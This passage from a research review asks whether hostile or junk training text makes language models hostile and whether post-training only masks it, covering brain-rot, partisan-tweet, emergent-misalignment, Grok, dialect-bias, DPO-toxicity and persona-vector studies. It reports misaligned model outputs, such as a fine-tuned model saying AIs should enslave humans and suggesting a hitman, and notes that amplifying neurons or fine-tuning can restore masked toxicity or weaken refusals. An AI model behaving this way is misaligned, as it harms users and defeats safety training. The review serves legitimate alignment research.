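Xing and colleagues summarize the results for the four models with Hedges' g, and describe effects above 0.3 as non-trivial. Hedges' g is the average difference between the junk and control models divided by the spread of scores within each group, with a correction for small samples. Here that spread reflects how much one Llama differs from three Qwens, and it would change if the researchers had picked other models.

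Applying the standard formula for two separate groups to the table gives an average difference of 11.5 points and a g of about 0.35. If we leave out Llama, the model that changed most, the average difference falls to 3.3 points but g rises to about 0.57, because the three Qwen models have similar scores. This is one more reason not to compare this g with the roughly 0.2 from television research.

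Under M1, all four models had raw reasoning scores 3.9 to 14.9 points lower after training on junk than after training on control posts. Agreeableness was also lower in all four, by 11 points in Llama and by less than three in each Qwen. Psychopathy was higher in all four, but by only about one point in two of the Qwens. Each of the remaining traits rose in some models and fell in others. Reasoning also declined in a larger model, Llama 3 70B, which lost five points on ARC-Challenge after training on junk, though the researchers compared it only with the original model and not with one trained on control posts.

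### Popularity and brevity are not hostility

Xing and colleagues ran classifiers on 5,000 posts from each set to measure hostility. On a scale from 0 to 1, average toxicity was 0.052 for M1 junk and 0.031 for its control posts. For M2, the averages were 0.054 and 0.017. Anger and insults were rare in every set, but more common in both kinds of junk than in the control posts.

The personality changes fit negative sentiment better than toxicity. M1 junk was more negative than its control posts (0.175 against 0.058) and lowered agreeableness in all four models. M2 junk raised agreeableness in all four and was less negative than its control posts (0.199 against 0.254), because those high-quality posts included long, gloomy commentary on politics. If toxicity were driving the changes, M2 junk should have lowered agreeableness more than M1 junk did, because M2's junk and control posts differ more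 in toxicity. The match with sentiment may be a coincidence, since there are only two comparisons, but it is a reason not to read the M1 results as an effect of hostility.

The researchers also tested length and popularity separately in Llama. Training on short rather than long posts, whatever their popularity, raised the risk score for harmful requests by 28.6 points. Training on popular rather than ignored posts, whatever their length, raised it by 6.4 points. The model's greater willingness to help with dangerous requests therefore came mostly from the posts' brevity. Popularity did more harm to reasoning, lowering scores by 16.6 points, compared with 10 for brevity.

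To study the effect of hostile discourse, researchers would have to sort posts by hostility and match them for length and popularity. Xing and colleagues had the data to do this, but they studied engagement.

### Whether the failed repair shows permanence

Xing and colleagues then tried to repair the Llama model trained on pure M1 junk. They increased the SFT from 5,000 examples to 50,000, which is nearly the whole Alpaca collection and has 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. They also tried more next-word training, on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4 or 1.2 million tokens of control posts, but this helped less than the extra SFT.

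| Distance from the original model | Before repair | After the best repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 20.0 | 17.3 |
| Long text | 22.9 | 9 |
| Harmful requests | 27.4 | 17.4 |

Xing and colleagues conclude that the model has "deeply internalized" the effect, but their attempted repair was too small to show that. They used about six million tokens of one general-purpose dataset, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues' post-training used 43 times as many example conversations. More supervised fine-tuning had been helping, and Xing and colleagues stopped because they had used up the dataset. Training on general instructions is also unlikely to stop a model from complying with dangerous requests, since earlier research found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

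Another problem is that the gaps are measured against a model that never trained on tweets, even though training on control posts alone had already lowered the reasoning score by five points. Giving the same 50,000 examples to a model trained on control posts would show how much of the remaining damage is due to junk. The researchers also report the repair only for abilities and safety, so it is unknown whether the psychopathy score came back down.

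The model may still have been able to reason to some extent. After six rounds of revising its answers in response to criticism from GPT-4o-mini, it skipped steps about as rarely as the original model. When it relied on its own criticism instead, its answers got worse. This is weak evidence that the ability survived, because GPT-4o-mini's criticism included some facts and logic as well as reminders to think.

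### Partisan posts and hostility to the other side

The experiment that comes closest to testing hostile discourse uses political tweets. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had each model write about a thousand sentences starting with "We are" and a thousand starting with "They are", then used a classifier to label them positive, neutral or negative. A model shows out-group hostility if its "They are" sentences are negative more often than its "We are" sentences.

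Researchers further trained twelve small models, most of them base models, to predict the next word in posts by American Republicans or Democrats. The odds of a negative sentence were 83% higher after "They are" than after "We are" before this training, and 550% higher afterwards. These percentages compare odds, so they look larger than the differences in probability. If 20% of "We are" sentences were negative, about 31% of "They are" sentences would be negative before training and 62% after. One model trained on Republican posts completed "They are" with "the evil Democrats who have failed America".

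Hu and colleagues then removed particular sentences from the tweets and trained the smallest GPT-2 model on what was left. They trained seven versions in all.

- Removing half of the negative sentences about "them", half of the positive ones about "us", or half of both reduced the bias only slightly.
- Removing all of either kind reduced it further.
- Removing all of both kinds brought the bias down to about the level of the original GPT-2, or below it.

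This is better evidence about hostility than the brain rot study, because the remaining text was still partisan tweets. The tweets' length, slang and subject matter can't explain the bias if removing the hostile and self-congratulatory sentences eliminates it. The result suggests that half a dose has nearly the full effect, as with the first hours of television in Potter's data. But none of the seven versions had an equal number of neutral sentences removed, so some of the reduction might come from having less text about groups of any kind.

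The measure is narrow, since a model just trained on partisan tweets would be expected to continue "They are" as another partisan tweet, and it might still write a polite letter. The measure also counts some sympathetic sentences as negative, such as a remark that some people are suffering. Hu and colleagues did not put the partisan models through post-training, so the experiment shows that hostile text changes what a model writes but doesn't show whether the change lasts. They found less out-group hostility in released models with preference training than in the base models they came from.

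In an earlier experiment, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the training of two models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit. They first used a classifier to remove hateful posts. They scored each model on the political compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives social and economic scores from −10 to 10. Left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved the social score by 1.6 points and news by 0.64. Training on more text for longer did not push the model to either extreme.

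The training also slightly changed how well the models detected hate speech against different groups. RoBERTa trained on left-leaning Reddit text scored 89.8 at detecting hate against Black people and 85.1 at detecting hate against white people. After training on right-leaning Reddit text, it scored 88.0 and 86.9. Even civil partisan text can therefore change what a model classifies as hostile, though the differences here were less than two points.

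GPT-4chan is the best-known model trained on openly hostile posts, but it is also the least informative. The YouTuber and researcher Yannic Kilcher made it in 2022 by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open base model, on posts from the 4chan board that Li and colleagues later used. He then let it post on the board, where it wrote much as the regulars did. That shows the model could imitate them, but not how it would have behaved elsewhere. In a video that Fortune (2022) quotes, Kilcher announced that training on 4chan posts had made the model more truthful. The Gradient describes its lead on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, as slight, and Kilcher admitted that the test had shortcomings.

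### Crude or harmful answers that change unrelated behaviour

Fine-tuning on an assistant's own replies changes its behavior more directly than fine-tuning on posts, which teach a model how other people write. The change can also spread far beyond the subject of the replies. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no comment. When they then asked it questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. These included a claim that AIs should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who had had enough of their husband consider a hitman. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

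This is the emergent misalignment that Tice and colleagues produced in all their models, whatever the pretraining data. Betley and colleagues found that it did not occur when the training code was secure, or when users had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. The insecure code was the same in the second case, so the model seems to learn from the intention a reply implies. If hostile replies work the same way, an insult a user requests for a play should do less harm than one the assistant volunteers.

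The effect also appeared in a base model, so it does not depend on post-training. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* offers an explanation for the spread: a model can learn to misbehave on one subject only, but misbehaving in general is a more stable and efficient way to fit the same examples. Experts surveyed before the result was known did not predict it.

A model can also pick up swearing from fine-tuning. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a post on an AI safety forum, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,000 encyclopedic answers that a model had rewritten with frequent swearwords but the same facts. Two checks by language models had already removed rewrites that were hostile to the reader or insulted a group.

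The fine-tuned model swore when answering unrelated questions and also became rude. When a user mentioned being bored, it called them a coward in cruder terms before offering to help, although the training data should have contained no insults to readers. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it often proposed radical left-wing policies, but usually citing their expected benefits. The author read the 75 answers that an automatic judge had rated worst and considered only a minority clearly malicious, but thought all of them suited a person who swears a lot. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* reports a similar spread to other behavior after fine-tuning on harmless answers that repeatedly mentioned excrement.

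This is the most direct evidence here that training on merely crude text can produce a hostile manner, but it is informal and rests on one small model and one main reader. The automatic judge marked down harmless answers for swearing even after the author instructed it not to, so the rate it reported was too high. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which tests eight models on thirteen fine-tuning datasets, warns that such rates depend heavily on the judge and the scoring threshold, and that two models with the same rate can misbehave in different ways. It also separates misalignment from lost ability, a distinction that applies to the brain rot study, where the Llama model with the highest psychopathy score had also lost a quarter of its accuracy on reasoning.

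Most of the datasets that cause emergent misalignment are synthetic, with a fault in nearly every answer. Human-written text has had a weaker effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, found that fine-tuning on incorrect human-written answers made models broadly misaligned only if the models also became slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. In the same study, 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. Xing and colleagues' 50,000 examples did not restore Llama's reasoning, so misaligned behavior may be much easier to suppress than a lost skill is to restore.

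## Correlations between training data and behaviour in released models

Researchers can also compare the behaviour of released models with their training data. This costs little and covers models that people use. But two released models almost never differ only in their data, so a difference in behaviour may have another cause. Hirsch's reanalysis exposed the same confounding problem in Gerbner's surveys.

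### Early suspicions about web text

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues had five models write without a prompt and scored the results for toxicity with Perspective. They used GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two settings of CTRL, a model that takes a label for the kind of text to write. All five typically produced at least one toxic text within 100 attempts. GPT-1, which was trained on unusually toxic data from books, needed the fewest attempts. CTRL with the Wikipedia label was the least toxic. One would expect this order if models pick up toxicity from their data.

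The differences were smaller when the models had prompts to continue. After non-toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was 44% for CTRL with the Wikipedia label, 50% for CTRL with the web label and 60% for GPT-1. The Wikipedia label only steers CTRL towards imitating Wikipedia, and the same model had also been trained on web pages. Gehman and colleagues treated it as a model trained only on Wikipedia and were surprised that it did so badly.

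For 1,225 of the prompts, each of the five models wrote at least one continuation that scored 0.9 for toxicity. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. The harmless ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of". A quotation mark introduces somebody else's speech, so an angry continuation is better evidence of what was in the model's training data than of how the model would respond to a user.

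Two years later, Meta released OPT-175B, a base model about the same size as GPT-3 whose training data included Reddit threads. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) reported in *OPT* that it continued prompts with toxic text more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. It was also better than GPT-3 at recognising racist and sexist statements, with an F1 score of 0.67 against 0.63 when given no examples, and 0.81 against 0.67 when given several. Zhang and colleagues suspected that unmoderated social media text had caused both differences. The 4chan experiment later produced the same combination of more toxic output and better recognition of toxic text.

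The link between OPT's Reddit training data and its behaviour remained a suspicion. Zhang and colleagues had to access GPT-3, their comparison model, through OpenAI's online service, which they thought might have added safety controls. Two tests of stereotyping also gave conflicting results. OPT preferred the stereotyped sentence slightly more often than GPT-3 on one (69.5% against 67.2%) and slightly less often on the other (59.9% against 60.8%). A second OPT trained without Reddit would have been the obvious comparison, but training the first had taken 992 graphics processors about two months.

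Such comparisons have since become harder. GPT-2, GPT-3 and OPT were base models, and Meta chose to release OPT without any measures against toxicity. Today's assistants go through post-training that makes open insults rare, so they differ too little in this behaviour for researchers to correlate it with training data. Most companies also do not publish their training data. Researchers have therefore studied the few models with open data, or asked post-trained models indirect questions.

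### Counting what a corpus contains

The most thorough count so far is of political content. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six open datasets used to train Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Two language models classified the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and when they disagreed, one model's label was used.

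The researchers then measured opinions on eight policy issues, such as welfare and migration. They asked each model to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, one of which proposes free childcare for all parents on at least three days a week. Agreement counts as support for a larger welfare state. Each statement came in 72 versions, and the model answered each version 30 times. For the training data, they calculated a stance on each issue as

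stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

If 300 documents support a larger welfare state and 100 oppose it, the stance is 0.5. The last column of the table shows how closely a model's eight stances matched those of its data.

| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 | .92 |
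| Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 | .91 |
| Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 | .88 |
| Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 | .66 |
| Olmo 3 SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 | .96 |
| Olmo 3 DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 | .93 |

These correlations are far larger than the .107 found in television research, but each is based on only eight data points. The 95% confidence interval for Falcon 2 runs from .46 to .98. Pythia's correlation is not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers.

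A bigger problem is that the pretraining datasets hardly differ from each other. Their stances have an average correlation of .96, so a model will seem to match a corpus it never read. If a model's correlation with its own corpus is a, and that corpus has a correlation of b with a second one, then the model's correlation with the second corpus must be at least

a × b − √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

With a = .88 and b = .96, the minimum is .71. The results therefore can't show that Falcon 2 got its opinions from its own data rather than from, say, a general tendency of language models to endorse popular policies. Gerbner had the same difficulty finding people who were truly unexposed.

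The results also don't show whether opinions from pretraining persist through post-training. Olmo's base model already leaned the same way as the later versions, but the political documents in its SFT data were skewed in the same direction as those in its pretraining data, and far more heavily. Post-training may therefore have preserved the lean or taught it again. Hostility is a better test of persistence, because post-training usually discourages it. Ceron and colleagues describe their correlations as "associative rather than causal".

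A similar study of hostility would count insults and threats in each open corpus and compare the counts with how each model behaves. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published one. Hu and colleagues, whose partisan training experiments also measured hostility to out-groups, came closest. They collected human-written sentences beginning "We are" and "They are" from four common pretraining corpora. The odds of a negative sentence were 70% higher after "They are" than after "We are" in the corpora, and 115% higher in the output of 56 models. If 20% of the "We are" sentences were negative, about 30% of the "They are" sentences in the corpora and 35% of those in the models' output would be negative.

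The researchers found no significant difference from the human average for 42 of the 56 models, as one would expect if models reproduce the hostility in ordinary web text. But the researchers compared every model with the average of the four corpora rather than with its own training data, so they could not test whether a model trained on more hostile text was more hostile.

### Models that read one news outlet

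Chu, Andreas and colleagues made the comparison with media research directly in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (2023). They trained separate copies of BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words, each on a week of coronavirus news from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or National Public Radio. Each copy then completed statements based on questions from national surveys. In one, closing most businesses was "[blank]" to deal with the outbreak, and the possible answers included "necessary" and "unnecessary".

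The original BERT gave "necessary" a probability of 18.8%. For each copy, the researchers divided the new probability by the original one, after adding in the probabilities of synonyms such as "required". For example, if training on a week of one outlet's news raised the probability from 18.8% to 28.2%, the score would be 1.5. The researchers compared these scores with the share of each outlet's audience who gave that answer.

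The correlation was .46, compared with .27 for BERT without the news. The scores still helped predict the answers after Chu and colleagues controlled for each audience's age, education, race and gender. Predictions also improved when they took into account how closely an audience followed the news.

These results are good evidence that a small amount of text can give a model's word predictions a recognisable slant. They are weaker evidence about how news affects people, because outlets also write for their existing audiences and people choose outlets they agree with. They do not show that the models acquired opinions they would express elsewhere. A copy of BERT trained on Fox News can predict Fox viewers' answers because it has learned how Fox writes. The researchers also did not give any copy the post-training that an assistant receives.

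### When direct and indirect questions get different answers

Post-training can change a model's statements about a group without changing its associations with the group's speech. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, using pairs of tweets with the same meaning in different dialects. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", in African American English, and its partner began "I am so happy", in standard American English. The researchers put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities of the next word, such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race. They also tested unpaired tweets in the two dialects and got similar results.

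"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The words the models associated most strongly with African American English were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In imaginary murder cases, they sentenced 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second to death.

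To see what post-training does, the researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They rated how favourable each model's associations were on a scale from −2 to 2.

| How the researchers asked | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Indirectly, through dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The direct answers improved greatly, while the small change in the indirect ones could be chance. Hofmann and colleagues are right that human feedback widened the gap between the two, but it did so by improving the direct answers, not by significantly worsening the hidden associations. OpenAI also changed other things between the two models, so human feedback may not explain all of the improvement.

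Hofmann et al. (2024) trace language models' prejudice against speakers of African American English to pretraining data, which includes mocking imitations of the dialect. They believe developers remove open racism through filtering and human feedback but do nothing about prejudice against a dialect. The explanation is plausible, but they did not count such imitations in any corpus or train a model without them. Teachers' corrections and job advice that treat the dialect as bad English could produce similar associations without any hostile posts. The results therefore show that post-training can fail to remove an association, but not how much hostile discourse contributed to it.

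Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar split with a different test. GPT-4 did very well on direct tests of bias. For example, when a question gave too little information to choose between two people, it said so 98% of the time. The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with ideas. They gave a model a list of words and told it to write one of two labels after each.

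Across eight post-trained models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one example, GPT-4 had to label 14 school subjects "boy" or "girl". It labelled five of the seven sciences "boy" and five of the seven humanities "girl". The bias score is the sum of these two stereotypical shares minus 1, or 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype. In another example, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", for a score of 1.

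Because the test forces a choice, a model might simply match words that usually go together. Its answers would then show knowledge of a stereotype but no inclination to act on it. The researchers partly addressed this objection with a second test that asked for decisions. Each model invented profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then recommended one to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. Most models tended to recommend Julia for the wedding workshop. Bias was again widespread in these decisions, but weaker than in the word lists.

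### Whether newer models still show the gap

Developers have replaced most of these models, but later tests give similar results. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits on a five-point scale. When the models rated each tweet separately, they rated standard English more favourably on nearly every trait, usually by a small or moderate amount. The gap was generally larger when they rated the two tweets together, as they might when ranking job applicants. DeepSeek's average effect size rose by about half.

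Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect in the prompt often increased the bias, which they present as contrary to Hofmann's results. But the experiments differed, because Hofmann and colleagues asked directly about African Americans and showed no tweet, while Kondapally's models saw both the dialect and the label. When the models rated tweets separately, the label made Llama and DeepSeek less biased. Kondapally and colleagues then trained Llama to give both tweets in a pair the same scores. When it rated tweets separately, this training reduced the gap on about half of the traits but widened it on others, so even training aimed at this bias did not reliably remove it.

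In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated Bai's word test on newer models, using 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias. They tested each model family with and without reasoning (working through intermediate steps before answering).

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
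| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the most informative because both scores came from the same model. Switching reasoning on did not change its parameters, so the associations must still have been there. Reasoning did not similarly reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative feel of the word "cause", which often comes before words like "damage". Apsel and Jones conclude that reasoning interacts specifically with stereotypes. One possible explanation is that post-training taught Claude to avoid stereotypes and that reasoning helps it detect them.

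These associations look masked, but the studies can't establish that because they lack a comparison model that was not trained on the stereotypes. Some biases may not come from the training text. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can form new biases as they try out different choices.

### Grok and the wrong suspect

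In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts on X. According to a congressional letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025), it also repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. Many people might have guessed the cause. X contains plenty of antisemitism, and xAI had trained Grok partly on X posts, as Czopek (2025) notes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

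The timing suggests a more immediate cause. Over the holiday weekend just before the posts, xAI had told Grok in its published instructions not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Late on July 7, a software update accidentally restored some old instructions for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that these instructions changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, one of them told Grok "You tell it like it is", and xAI said the update made Grok draw on existing posts even when they were extremist. In the apology reprinted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model".

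xAI had an interest in saying that its model was sound, and its explanation changed. Its first statement, which Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes, had spoken of updating the model, and Musk blamed Grok for being too compliant with users. Still, a company can change a chatbot's instructions in minutes, while what the model learned in pretraining stays the same from one day to the next. Instructions are therefore the better explanation for why the posts began when they did.

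The instructions in the software update do not fully explain why Grok went as far as praising Hitler. A model with different training might have followed them by being blunt about tax policy. To find out whether the X posts in Grok's training data mattered, xAI would have to give the same instructions and live posts to a version of Grok trained without X posts. An outsider who saw only the training data and the antisemitic output would have found a convincing correlation and probably missed the software update's role.

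### What would turn a correlation into evidence of cause

More released models would help only if their training data differed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .5 at the usual significance level, a researcher needs about 29 independent models. A correlation of .3 requires about 85. Ceron and colleagues settled on three families because many other open models share data. The open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 have seven datasets in common.

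Better measurements and controls could make up for some of this shortage:

- Researchers should count the hostile text in each model's own data, including its post-training data. A developer's description of its filters is a poor substitute. OpenAI excluded offensive forums when it collected GPT-2's data, yet Gehman and colleagues found twice the share of toxic documents there as in the open replica.
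- A model should resemble its own corpus more than it resembles other models' corpora. If it doesn't, the match probably reflects something that all the corpora share.
- Hostility should increase after the model has read the hostile text. Researchers can check this with copies of a model saved during training, but only if the amount of hostile text changes along the way, for instance at the start of midtraining.
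- The models need the same post-training, and researchers should test them before and after it, both directly and indirectly. They should also use the same instructions and keep live web content out of the prompts, since either could produce a difference like Grok's.
- Someone then has to train several models with and without the suspected text, replacing it in the second group with civil text of similar length and subject. The other checks can show which text is worth this expense, but only such an experiment can rule out causes that nobody thought to measure.

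## What remains inside the model after post-training

Hofmann's dialect experiment suggested that post-training can leave some of a model's associations in place. Behavioural tests can only hint at this, but researchers can also examine the internal activity of open models. They have found directions in this activity for toxicity and malice that form early in pretraining and remain after post-training. Such a direction could reflect an inclination to hostility that post-training has masked, or it could simply encode what hostility looks like.

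### How researchers look for a trait

A model's internal state is a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. Each layer reads this list and adds its output to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and in most of their methods they look for a direction in it.

To build a linear probe, researchers run many labelled comments through the model and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally for each comment. They fit one weight to each number so that the weighted sum is high for toxic comments and low for the rest. Together the weights form a direction, and the further a text's activations lie along it, the higher the probe's estimate of the text's toxicity.

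A persona vector comes from text that the model writes itself. Runjin Chen and colleagues developed the method for assistants in 2025, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted it to base models. It is a difference of means:

persona vector = mean activity when the model expresses the trait − mean activity when it suppresses the trait

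The researchers define the trait "evil" as actively seeking to harm or manipulate people. In one of their test situations, someone finds a neighbour's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside, and an evil answer is to keep the cash and return the empty wallet. Base models aren't trained to follow instructions, so the researchers described a malicious man called Alex, added "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside", and let the model continue. They did the same with a kind and ethical Alex. They used 20 situations and five pairs of descriptions. A second language model scored the continuations, and the researchers discarded any that were incoherent or did not fit the intended Alex. They then averaged the model's activity over the remaining continuations for each kind of Alex and subtracted one average from the other.

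Both Alexes find the same wallet, so whatever the model represents about wallets and neighbours should largely cancel out. As an invented example with only three dimensions, suppose the average is (5, 2, 1) for the malicious Alex and (2, 2, 5) for the kind one. Subtracting the second from the first gives a persona vector of (3, 0, −4). The middle number, which might concern wallets, is zero because it was the same in both averages.

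Steering tests whether the direction influences what the model writes. At each token, the researchers change the activity h to

h + c × μ × v / |v|

where v is the persona vector, |v| its length, μ the typical length of the model's activity at that layer, and c the strength. The vector in the example has length 5. If μ is 20 and c is 0.5, steering adds 10 units in its direction, or (6, 0, −8). If the model then writes crueller text, the direction has a causal effect, which a probe alone cannot show.

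Probes and persona vectors find only what researchers thought to look for. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to rebuild a model's activity from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. OpenAI's version for GPT-4o has 2.1 million features and uses 64 per token. Researchers interpret a feature mainly by reading the texts that activate it most.

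### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

The claim that DPO masks toxicity comes from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Lee, Bai and colleagues, a different team from the one that built TRAIT. They studied GPT-2 Medium, a base model with 355 million parameters. Their probe classified comments as toxic or non-toxic with 94% accuracy, and they used its direction to search for the parts of the model that produce toxic words.

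Each layer of this model has 4,096 neurons. Each neuron has a key, which determines when it activates, and a value, which it then adds to the residual stream. The researchers selected the 128 neurons whose values pointed closest to the probe's direction. One of these neurons made words such as "idiots", "stupid" and "smug" more likely.

They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out extremely toxic text, the average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the parameters hardly changed, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons. Tiny changes across earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream away from the toxic neurons' keys, so these neurons became less active.

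The original GPT-2's most likely next word after "You are such a piece of" is a swearword. After DPO, the most likely word is "work", and the text continues admiringly, but the swearword and "trash" are still among the five most likely words.

To check their explanation, the researchers multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten, which makes the neurons easier to activate. Toxicity went back up to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. This is good evidence that the toxic neurons still worked. It doesn't show that the change exactly reversed DPO, because the researchers compared the altered model with an unaltered GPT-2, and amplifying the same neurons in GPT-2 might have made it more toxic too.

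### Why a few toxic neurons explain little of the effect

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Andrew Lee also worked on, revised this account. The researchers studied GPT-2 Medium and three newer base models. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these neurons' activity, this should have reproduced most of its effect.

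| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Original with 256 neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% |

(The scores come from a different classifier, so GPT-2's 0.545 here and 0.453 in the earlier study describe the same model.)

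The rest of the effect came from small shifts in neurons throughout the network. A little over half of these neurons moved away from the toxicity direction and the others moved towards it, leaving a net reduction. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that moved away into four groups, according to whether their values pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activity was positive or negative before DPO. Copying the post-DPO activity of all four groups into the original models lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did, and by more in two models. This is partly because the researchers selected only neurons that had moved in the right direction, but the result does show that the reduction involves tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons.

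Why would DPO produce a general shift rather than remove anything? *MetaSteer* (2026), which is about steering, offers a mathematical reason. A model's probability for a word grows exponentially with the product of its final activity h and the word's own vector e. For one polite and one rude candidate,

log P(polite) − log P(rude) = h · (e_polite − e_rude)

DPO rewards a wider gap, and the most direct way to widen it is to move h along the difference between the two word vectors. *MetaSteer* approximates the effect of a whole DPO run as adding one fixed direction to h, whatever the prompt. As far as this holds, subtracting that direction would undo DPO without teaching the model toxicity again. The equation is exact only for a single choice between two words, so extending it to a full training run is an approximation.

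Yang and colleagues keep the main conclusion of the earlier study and call the harmful capabilities "thinly masked". They infer from how slight and widespread the shifts are that a small disruption almost anywhere in the network could bring the toxicity back. In both studies, DPO was the only post-training and targeted only toxicity, so neither shows what remains after a company's full sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

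### Persona vectors from the start of pretraining to the finished assistant

The Allen Institute has published intermediate versions of Olmo 3, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues could study the model at many points in its training. They took 17 versions of the 7-billion-parameter base model, saved between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens into training, and tried to extract four persona vectors from each: evil, impolite, sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear) and humorous.

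Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. They may have existed earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherently about Alex. The model was still crude at 21 billion tokens. Asked to continue a sentence about Alex dealing with business competitors, it wrote that he would produce a lot of things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them.

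Steering towards evil reached its full effect within about 12 billion tokens of pretraining, whereas steering towards humour hardly worked even at the end. The researchers also tried random directions, and vectors made after shuffling the labels on the malicious and kind continuations. Both had effects close to zero, while the real vectors had effects three to ten times larger, so steering in an arbitrary direction does not make the model cruel.

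The vectors kept changing during pretraining. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with their final versions, which is well above chance, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a similarity near zero. Early vectors still worked on the finished assistant, after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, although later ones generally worked better.

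To see what each stage of post-training does, the researchers added the base model's vectors to the assistant after that stage and measured how much the trait score rose.

- After SFT, only the impolite vector had less effect than it had on the base model. The other three had more, which the researchers regard as a side effect of their method, at least for evil.
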